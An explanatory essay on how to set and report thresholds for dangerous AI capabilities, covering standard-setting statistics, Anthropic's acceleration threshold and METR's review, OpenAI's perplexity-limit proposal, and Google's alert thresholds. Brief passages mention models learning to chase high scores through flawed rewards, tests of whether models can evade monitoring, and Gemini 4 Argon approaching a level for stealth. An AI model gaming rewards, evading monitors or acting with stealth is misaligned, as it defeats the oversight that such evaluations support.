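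Other methods start with people whose competence has already been judged. A board can test one group it knows to be competent and another it knows is not, and set the pass mark where the two score distributions cross. It can also test people whose supervisors consider them borderline, and use their median score. The VCT's average comes only from experts, so it can't show where experts and non-experts separate. For a dangerous capability, the most useful groups to compare would be advisers who had successfully guided novices through the laboratory work and advisers who had tried and failed, with the work done on harmless organisms instead of dangerous ones.

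Hofstee's method is a compromise between the standard judges want and the failure rate they will tolerate. The judges name the lowest and highest acceptable pass marks and failure rates. On a graph of failure rate against pass mark, the analyst draws a line from the lowest mark and highest failure rate to the highest mark and lowest failure rate. The cut score is the mark where this line meets the curve of actual failure rates. For the 2017 Korean medical licensing exam, *Possibility of using the yes/no Angoff method as a substitute* gives acceptable marks of 56.25% to 69.5%, acceptable failure rates of 4.0% to 10.2% and a cut score of 61.9%, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 7.6% on the line.

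This method is poorly suited to dangerous capabilities. Instead of choosing a tolerable failure rate, a developer would choose what share of models to put under safeguards, so the cost of the safeguards would help determine which models count as dangerous.

Park and colleagues had the same six professors apply four methods to the same 250-item exam, which 2,622 people had taken. (In the Ebel method, judges sort the items by difficulty and relevance and estimate a pass rate for each category.)

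| Method | Cut score out of 100 | Candidates who would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Angoff | 71.3 | 37.0% |
| Bookmark | 64.5 | 22.6% |
| Ebel | 62.2 | 20.3% |
| Hofstee | 62.0 | 20.3% |

The choice between the Angoff and Hofstee methods determined whether 438 people passed or failed. The Angoff pass mark was above 70, the highest mark the professors had called acceptable when they used Hofstee's method.

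An Angoff panel for the VCT would have to imagine the weakest adviser who could still get a novice past the obstacles. That is harder than imagining a new radiographer on their first day, as Park and colleagues' judges did, because nobody has watched such an adviser at work.

### The standard error of a cut score

If judges work independently, the standard error of their average is the standard deviation of their individual cut scores divided by the square root of the number of judges:

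SE = s / √n

In *Cut-scores revisited*, the pass marks suggested by 17 judges averaged 60.47%, with a standard deviation of 11.36 points. The standard error of that average is 11.36/√17, or 2.76 points. With so few judges, the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.12 instead of 1.96 and runs from about 54.6% to 66.3%. Halving the standard error would take 68 judges.

*Standard setting* cites recommendations for panels of 5 to 10, 10 to 15, and 5 to 30 judges. If the judges disagreed by the same amount, the standard error would be 5.1 points with five judges and 2.1 with thirty.

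Practice and discussion reduce disagreement among judges. In *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams* (Yim and Shin, 2020), 16 nursing professors set pass marks for two mock exams in turn. The standard error fell from 2.2 points on the first exam to 1.6 on the second, and the number of items whose first-round ratings had a standard deviation above 20 points fell from 36 to 3. But according to *Insights into the Angoff method*, discussion has reduced the variation within panels without bringing their estimates closer to the actual pass rates. Judges who have talked to one another are also no longer independent, so the formula can make their cut score look more certain than it is.

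The formula also omits the effect of the choice of standard-setting method. On the forty-item test with all its items at the cut, an error of 2.76 percentage points in the pass mark is only about 0.07 units of ability. The nine-point difference between Park and colleagues' Angoff and Hofstee marks would be about 0.24 units, slightly more than the test's standard error of 0.21.

An average of experts' scores also has sampling error. The percentiles in the VCT table suggest that experts' scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points, so the average of 25 experts' scores would have a standard error of about three points.

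### Zones and counts in the same system card

Anthropic set its thresholds differently in other tests of Opus 4. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% rules the capability out, a score above 80% rules it in, and a score in between calls for more evidence. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, so only the first was above the rule-in threshold. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. Anthropic noted that Sonnet 4 was below the rule-in threshold, but both scores were also above the rule-out threshold, so these tasks alone could not rule the capability out.

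These scores came from the best of five attempts. If every attempt at the second task had the same chance of success, Opus 4's 72% from five attempts would correspond to about 22% from one, well inside the rule-out zone. A developer therefore has to set the number of attempts when it sets the zones.

Another test had 33 questions about biological weapons, which novices, people with relevant degrees and experts with doctorates had also answered. Anthropic set the threshold at matching or beating the experts on 27 questions. For a model whose true rate is exactly 27 in 33, the standard error from chance is 6.7 percentage points, or about two questions, and the model would miss the threshold 39% of the time. That would be a serious weakness for a model near the threshold, but Opus 4 matched or beat the experts on only 17 questions. A model at the threshold would score that low less than once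 in 10,000 tries. Anthropic was more worried about the human grading, which it considered unreliable, though graders would have had to misjudge ten questions to hide that Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

For LAB-Bench, Anthropic required human-level performance on all four task types it had selected. Opus 4 reached that level on three but was far below it on the fourth, figure interpretation. Requiring success on all four makes a false rule-out more likely. A model exactly at the human level on every task type has about an even chance of scoring above that level on each, so if the errors are independent, it meets the full requirement only about 6% of the time.

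### The average score or the best of 30

Anthropic had no clear pass mark for a set of "creative biology" questions, which SecureBio designed as a weak proxy for developing new weapons. No human baseline existed yet, although SecureBio's researchers expected experts to score about 10%. Anthropic instead compared each model with its predecessor and treated similar scores as weak evidence against a large increase in capability. Opus 4 scored 0.45 ± 0.08 and Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41 ± 0.1. If "±" marks a 95% interval and the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is −0.09 to +0.17. Anthropic warned that a series of small increases could cross an important threshold unnoticed, and didn't count the result as a strong rule-out.

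The 0.45 is an average over attempts. When Anthropic counted only the best of 30 attempts at each question, Opus 4 scored 0.81. With a pass mark anywhere between those two values, the model would fail if scored on its average and pass if scored on its best attempts.

Anthropic preferred the average because the answers are hard to verify, so an attacker with 30 different answers wouldn't know which one to use. The best attempt is the better measure if answers are easy to check. For example, an attacker trying to break into a computer can see whether an attempt worked and try again if it didn't. When the best attempt is scored, the test should allow as many attempts as the attacker could make, which is only a few if checking each answer takes weeks of laboratory work.

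The relative difference grows when a plan has several steps. Suppose it has five independent steps, each as hard for the model as these questions. Without a way to check answers, an attacker gets all five right 0.45⁵ of the time, or about 2%. With a reliable check after every step and 30 attempts at each, the attacker gets all five right 0.81⁵ of the time, or about 35%.

An attacker who can't check answers may still beat the model's average accuracy by asking many times and using the most common answer. If a model is right 60% of the time on a question, the majority of 31 independent answers is right about 87% of the time. On a question the model usually gets wrong, voting lowers accuracy if the wrong answers agree. An evaluator who already has repeated attempts can score the most common answer directly, without running the model again.

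When an attacker can check only part of the work, the right score to use is probably between the model's average and its best of several attempts. One of Reflection AI's tests gives a model screening software that can check part of a DNA design but can't show whether the whole plan would work in a laboratory. Beam averaged 27.9% on this test, but scored 51.6% when only the best of three attempts at each task counted. It ranked eleventh of the 13 models by average and fifth by best attempt.

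### Grader error near the line

The VCT can be scored without a grader, but written answers and long tasks need one, and AI models now do much of this grading. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average, even though all 12 correlated similarly with human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Correlation only reflects the order of the essays, so it can't reveal a grader that takes 100 points off every one.

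When there is a pass mark, the AI grader's harshness leads to wrong decisions. In the worst case, 56% of the results at the cut score were false fails. Calibrating the grader against human-scored essays reduced this to 10%, and 30 to 100 such essays gave most of the possible improvement. Averaging repeated grades from the same model made them more consistent but no more accurate.

In a dangerous-capability test, a harsh grader causes false rule-outs. Changing the grader's version is also a risk. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted the scores, by up to 133 points, or 13% of the scale. That is three times the difference between Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 on the creative biology questions. An evaluator who compares a new model with an old one should therefore use the same version of the grader for both. If the pass mark comes from human experts, the grader should mark their answers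 too, with the source of each answer hidden. A grader that is equally harsh on everyone then lowers the pass mark along with the model's score.

### From a score to an estimate of risk

None of these methods shows how much harm a score corresponds to. Some researchers ask experts to estimate that directly. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises ranked by how long the fastest human team took. They chose five exercises, with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they asked cybersecurity experts to suppose that it was the hardest one an AI model could solve, and to estimate the chance that a criminal group with that model would succeed in creating malware for an attack on a large company. The experts then discussed their estimates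 in groups and revised them.

The starting point was professional forecasters' estimate of a 25% chance without AI. The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. These estimates were too uncertain for a developer to choose the highest acceptable probability and use the matching exercise as its cut score. If the limit were 50%, for example, the developer couldn't tell whether even a perfect score crossed it. Only seven experts answered every question, they disagreed widely, and Murray and colleagues excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question.

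*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the approach to every step of an attack, with the same experts estimating all of them. That takes a lot of expert time, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) tests AI models in place of the experts. The probabilities from these simulated experts were within 6% of the human ones on average. But the simulated experts sometimes estimated less risk from a model that could solve a harder task than from one that could solve only an easier one. A curve of estimated risk against task difficulty could then cross a risk limit several times, leaving no single cut score.

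The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* links VCT performance to epidemic risk through a survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to do so before 2030, but tests with SecureBio showed that o3 had matched the top team by April 2025.

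Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5%. Yet when Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The groups and the exact questions differed, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that once a model actually passes the threshold, people may not raise their estimate of the risk as much as they predicted. The later group's estimates also varied widely, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%.

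Parry and colleagues asked the same people how future results from the laboratory trial with 153 novices would change their estimates of outbreak risk. If 25% of novices completed the core tasks with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of them succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. On these estimates, a developer that would accept at most a doubling of the risk would set its threshold slightly below a 25% success rate. However, the virologists in the survey had predicted that 40% of novices would succeed with AI in the original trial, and only 5.2% did, so their judgment of what novices can do is a doubtful basis for a cut score.

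## A disputed threshold: AI that speeds up AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research relies on evidence of how fast a series of models improves, not on a set of test questions. On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but on different grounds.

### The wording and its revisions

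Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", for which Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. It compares that rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

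Doubling the pace means making as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain.

Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it separated the automation of entry-level research work from dramatic acceleration. Version 3.0, in February 2026, described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, version 3.1 clarified that this did not mean doubling researchers' productivity, as some readers had thought. Version 3.4 also excluded cases in which progress is no faster than before but would have been far slower without AI, because whatever is slowing progress might go on cancelling AI's contribution. Anthropic conceded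 that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Both clarifications excluded a way of meeting the threshold, and the second took effect a week before 15 July, the cutoff date for model coverage in Anthropic's next risk report. The reasons are sensible, since Anthropic wants to catch runaway improvement and a flat trend doesn't show that. But when a result is already close to the threshold, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change clarifies the threshold or moves it.

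Anthropic also writes in version 3 that it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a system has passed a threshold. It asks developers for a strong argument that risks are low, and no longer ties future safeguards to fixed lists of controls. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) had reported that confidently ruling out the research threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult". It had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but had to rely on assessments more subjective than it would have liked.

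Version 3 also changed the effect of uncertainty. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic needed an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold, so an imprecise trial was enough to bring in stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Now the research threshold counts as met if Anthropic determines that it is, with no stated level of confidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company both promises a good argument and decides what counts as one. Anthropic accepts part of this objection, writing that developers may disagree about what good risk assessment looks like and that third parties should ideally judge the arguments.

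### The evidence up to the autumn

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey about the use of its models. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, the coarseness and framing of its questions, and people's difficulty in judging how much AI helps them.

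By August, Anthropic was also using trends in its models' capabilities. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed AI had been a key factor in the faster trends since then.

METR read the unredacted version and thought the public one understated the acceleration. It calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. That is below 2, but if the estimate was about as uncertain as METR's own later one, there was a nearly even chance that the true factor was above 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but called it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.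 Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

According to Mowshowitz, the speed-up estimated in Anthropic's system cards rose during the autumn, from at least 1.5 in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model. METR's estimate of 1.9 also counted newer models that Anthropic had not released. Including them raised the estimate by 0.2, to within 0.1 of the threshold.

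Anthropic also tracks how much of the work AI does. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that in August, for 26% of the measured research and development work, Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction under human oversight, up from less than 1% in February. This supports the claim that AI contributes to the research, but a share of tasks can't be converted directly into a rate of progress.

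### How METR estimated the speed-up

METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 key employees. Their main public figure uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI created the original index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150.

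The estimated speed-up is the rate at which scores rose after October 2025 divided by the rate before. The proportional errors of the two rates combine as they did for the ratio of scores in the Claude Opus 4 trial.

METR estimated a speed-up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. An invented example shows why the interval is wide. Suppose scores rose by 15 points a year over 19 months and then by 28.5 points a year over the next 12, with eight evenly spaced models in each period. If individual models differ from the trend by about three points, the two estimated slopes have standard errors of 2.1 and 3.2 points a year, or 14% and 11% of the slopes themselves. The log of their ratio then has a standard error of 0.18, which gives a 95% interval for the speed-up of 1.3 to 2.7.

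METR's interval corresponds to a standard error of about 0.16. With an estimate of 1.9, METR would have needed a standard error of 0.03, and so about 26 times as much data, to conclude with 95% confidence that the pace was below double. The designer of an ordinary test can get more data by writing more items at the threshold, but here each data point is a new model, and a company produces only a few a year.

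METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. That range reflects the judgement of most of the project's staff after weighing all the evidence, though some disagreed, and is not a confidence interval.

They also judged that AI probably caused most of the speed-up, and were confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train a model) had not caused it. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If the pace of progress rose with roughly the 0.28 power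 of research labour, a 12-fold gain in labour would double the pace. But the self-reports may be too high, and METR found them hard to interpret.

METR saw no significant bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, which is relevant to the policy's condition about even greater acceleration. But METR was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as new information arrived.

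### How the baseline and the scale affect the figure

METR gives reasons why its estimate could be too high. The index favours tasks with checkable answers, influences other than AI may have mattered more than METR thought, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index had at times understated growth in real-world effects.

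A slow early period matters because Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress made without significant help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress across the industry sped up earlier, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. On three of four measures, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models described the results best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Epoch compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later results, which guards against finding an acceleration that isn't there. Several accelerating curves predicted about equally well, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

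Suppose Anthropic's scores rose by 8 points a year for the first seven months of METR's baseline period and by 16 points a year for the last twelve. The average over the whole period is about 13 points a year, and a pace 1.9 times as fast is about 25. That is only 1.55 times the pace of the last twelve months. Whether those twelve months are a fair baseline depends on whether they cover three generations of models and whether AI was already contributing significantly to the research by then.

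The ratio also depends on the scale. Birnbaum showed that an analyst can stretch an ability scale without changing the order of the test-takers. Stretching it does change which periods of progress look fast. If a model's time horizon grows from one hour to four in one year and from four to 16 in the next, the pace is constant on a logarithmic scale, but in hours the second year's gain is four times the first year's. Anthropic's policy refers to "aggregate capabilities" without naming a scale, although its example of ninefold and 81-fold gains implies a logarithmic one.

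### What readers could not check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

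A reader can therefore examine the benchmark trend but can't tell how much the hidden evidence should move the estimate from 1.9 towards 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

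Publishing results can reveal company secrets, but a summary number reveals less than a description of the method. A company could let an outside evaluator publish the estimate from each line of evidence, with its interval, and withhold how the company achieved the speedup. Even the estimates may reveal something if the line of evidence is itself secret.

### Observed or expected acceleration

On 10 November, Anthropic wrote in an amendment to the prospectus for its public share offering that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on observations of current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, had said that Anthropic didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because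 the card concerns one model and the prospectus concerns the company's research as a whole.

Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as saying that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already, based on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy. Her view doesn't contradict the majority view in METR's review, which concerned July, three months before the period the new estimate described.

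Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how much confidence "observe" requires. Cotra's reading is strongest if the best available judgement is enough, since METR judged that the pace had about doubled, attributed most of the gain to AI, and saw a significant risk of further acceleration. If "observe" requires 95% confidence, the evidence falls well short. When the benchmark interval is read as a probability distribution, the chance that the pace had at least doubled was only about 40%.

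The case for counting expectations is that the trend becomes visible late. In the invented example above, suppose the pace suddenly triples and Anthropic completes a new model about every seven weeks. Even if the new scores follow the faster trend closely, Anthropic could not show with 95% confidence that the pace had more than doubled until the fifth model, about seven months later. By then it would have made progress that would have taken 21 months at the old rate. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

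Forecasts are harder to check, however. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or by when, and it redacted the forecasts that METR had seen. A forecast without a date is hard to prove wrong. A company could also declare a threshold met early, when doing so places little burden on it, or delay the declaration by forecasting a slowdown.

Most of Anthropic's plans apply whether the doubling has been observed or is only expected. They include ambitious security research and comprehensive logging of AI development, with AI searching the logs for threats. But the duty to obtain a full external review depends on the model. It applies when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. If Anthropic has met the threshold only through models it expects to build, it isn't clear whether the reports on its current models need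 that review.

### The dispute over perplexity

While Anthropic and METR were measuring progress with benchmarks, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for comparing developers' models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln p over a text, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

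Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI published its own perplexity figures back to GPT-3.5. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) gives about 0.99 for that model, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the newest. These must be losses, because perplexity can't be lower than 1. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea, and Cotra called perplexity a natural measure to track and limit.

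Loss has several advantages as a measure. Every token in a text is a separate result, so a long enough text makes the statistical error very small. Loss also remains useful when models improve, whereas benchmarks run out of hard questions. Developers can measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model shows its final abilities on benchmarks only later, so loss could give an earlier warning than a trend in capability scores.

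In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on the company's behalf. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model's successful attempts. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, includes his comparison of losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index.

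| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3, whereas a limit at a capability score of 140 would have stopped o3 and allowed GPT-4.5. Measuring the loss more precisely would not fix this, because the error comes from using loss as a proxy for the capability that the limit is meant to control.

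Kaplan also warned that developers can game the measure once it becomes a target. A limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach models to pursue high scores. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that losses are hard to compare between developers because their training data differ and their models divide text into tokens differently, though he still considers the figures highly useful.

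Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a cap would leave uncontrolled. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did among the best such models, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading developers, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. If the best models gained 15 points a year, models held at the cap would still gain about eight. A cap meant to represent a fixed level of capability would therefore need regular tightening. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would hold under a cap, because developers would then put all their effort into the other methods.

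These objections apply less to Pachocki's position than to a limit on perplexity alone. By Kaplan's account, Pachocki proposed limits based on loss together with other measurements, and he concedes that reasoning techniques can raise ability without changing the score. Kaplan wants to combine capability benchmarks with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. He also wants developers to wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. His preferred benchmarks are biased towards tasks with checkable answers, a weakness METR noted in its own estimate.

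### Reporting a result when the line is contested

An evaluator can show how much of the disagreement over Anthropic's threshold comes from differing interpretations rather than from the data, but can't settle what the threshold should mean. The table applies the published 2026 evidence to several interpretations of the threshold.

| Reading of the threshold | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate of the observed pace is at least double | 1.9 from benchmarks, about 2 in METR's judgement | On the line |
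| Observed pace is at least double, with 95% confidence | Interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Not ruled in |
| Observed pace is below double, with 95% confidence | Interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Not ruled out |
| Anthropic expects the pace to double | Unpublished forecasts | Met, according to Anthropic |
| Pace is at least double what it would be without AI (excluded in July) | AI probably caused most of the speed-up | Probably not met, at 1.3 to 1.9 |
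| Researchers are at least twice as productive (excluded in April) | Self-reports of about 12 times | Met, if the self-reports are roughly right |
| A model could replace all the researchers | Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 does not seem close | Not met |

(The range of 1.3 to 1.9 assumes that the overall speed-up is 1.9 and that AI accounts for between half and all of the increase.)

A full estimate lets readers apply a definition that the evaluator didn't choose. "Less than a factor of 2" tells them only which side of one threshold the estimate fell on. Reporting 1.97 with an interval in August would have shown that the true value was almost as likely to be above 2 as below it. The two rows about 95% confidence use the same interval and are both correct, so a developer that publishes only "not ruled in" omits that the threshold was not ruled out either.

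The developer needs to set its definitions before the data arrive. For a pace threshold, these include the scale, the baseline period, whether unreleased models count, and whether a model is dated by the end of its training or by its release. The developer also has to state the confidence it requires and, if expectations count, how far ahead it may look. If a definition turns out to be wrong, the developer can change it for the next assessment and report the current result under both versions. Anthropic could have done this with its July revision by also reporting the August verdict under the April wording.

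Evidence from outside the benchmarks can help where the trend is imprecise. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures, including randomised trials of researchers with and without AI, the time researchers spend on different work, and the share of research spending that goes on capital such as computing power. They argue that no single measure tracks automation perfectly, but that each can make up for weaknesses in others. A company could report the more sensitive measures to auditors or governments in confidence. The measures can show whether AI caused a change of pace, but the results of several would be consistent with a speed-up either above or below a factor of 2.

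## Deciding when the threshold's position is uncertain: early-warning lines

Anthropic's research threshold was hard to apply because people interpreted its wording differently. A clearly worded threshold can be just as hard to apply if nobody knows which test score corresponds to it. Google DeepMind deals with this by setting an alert threshold below each dangerous level. It examines more closely any model that reaches the alert threshold, so that it has time to respond before a model reaches the dangerous level.

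### How Google's alert thresholds work

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets critical capability levels, the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along the main paths Google has identified. An alert threshold marks the point at which a model might reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment. Google can base this threshold on test results, expert judgement or other evidence. In the first version of the framework, Google DeepMind (2024) already planned to test models often enough to have notice before they reached a critical level.

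Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it, and repeats the assessment only if a later version is materially more capable. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* relies on the assessment of Gemini 3.7 Flash, a model that had reached none of the levels. The distance between the two lines therefore has to cover any progress between full assessments. Google may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress is too fast for that buffer.

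When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google estimates how close the model is to the critical level and writes a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. If Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level is distant, the plan may instead change the alert threshold. Changing it is sensible if the old threshold was too cautious, but this option also lets a developer move a threshold because a model has crossed it.

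Google adds a separate safety margin when it decides whether a model has reached a critical level, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The margin allows for the limits of the tests and of the threat models, which describe how an attacker might use AI. If Google cannot rule out that a model is at the critical level, it says so and applies safeguards accordingly.

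### The models that reached an alert

| Model | High-impact cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert reached, critical level not met | Alert reached; critical level not ruled out at first, later judged not met |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Alert reached, critical level not met | Alert not reached, under a revised framework |
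| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Could not rule out that it was approaching the critical level | The same, for biological information |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*. The alert had therefore been in force for at least 11 months when Google reported that it could no longer rule out that a model was approaching the critical level. But once several models in a row have crossed an early-warning line, another crossing gives little information about how close the latest model is to the dangerous level.

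Google's cyber test had the same weakness. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of the test and none of the 13 in the second, so the first set was too easy to measure the model well and the second was too hard. If a model fails 13 independent challenges, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate for that kind of challenge is still 21%. Challenges of intermediate difficulty would have shown more about how far the model was from the critical level.

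Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the biology and chemistry alert that Deep Think had reached, but it doesn't appear to have been weaker. It scored significantly higher on LAB-Bench, and its score on the Virology Capabilities Test did not change significantly. Between the two models, Google had revised its framework to put more weight on expected real-world harm. It kept safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution.

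By October 2026, Google was less confident about its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon. Google also could not rule out that the model was approaching a "tracked" level for stealth and awareness of its situation, according to the safety report summary quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google had added tracked levels in April to cover significant risks below the critical levels. It first gave Argon only to trusted cybersecurity defenders, as The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports, and planned to widen access later.

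The critical levels are themselves hard to locate. To set the cyber level, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years. One or two experts per attack estimated what every stage of it had cost, and Google estimated how much of the attack AI could automate. With so few experts, a different selection might have led to a different level. The level may also move as people discover new software vulnerabilities and patch old ones. For this reason, an industry body's report, Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), calls clear cyber thresholds inherently difficult to establish. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the tracked levels but objects that Google still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

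### Precaution at OpenAI and in European rules

OpenAI also applies safeguards without proof that a model has reached a threshold. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology, it described the safeguards it was preparing. In July it treated ChatGPT agent as a High-capability model in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

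OpenAI used the same reasoning at the more severe Critical level in August 2026. A model reaches that level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out for Astra, a then-unreleased model. Its evidence was expert opinion and a few days of preliminary tests. OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, monitored all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal uses that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

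OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the dangerous level, and Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 for the same reason. Google's alert is meant to come earlier, while the company can still rule out the critical level.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to include an explicit safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment, weak elicitation and safeguard failures. The Code doesn't give a formula or a minimum width. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for a hypothetical developer, includes standards for evaluation teams, their resources and outside assessors.

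### The chance that a model is above the threshold

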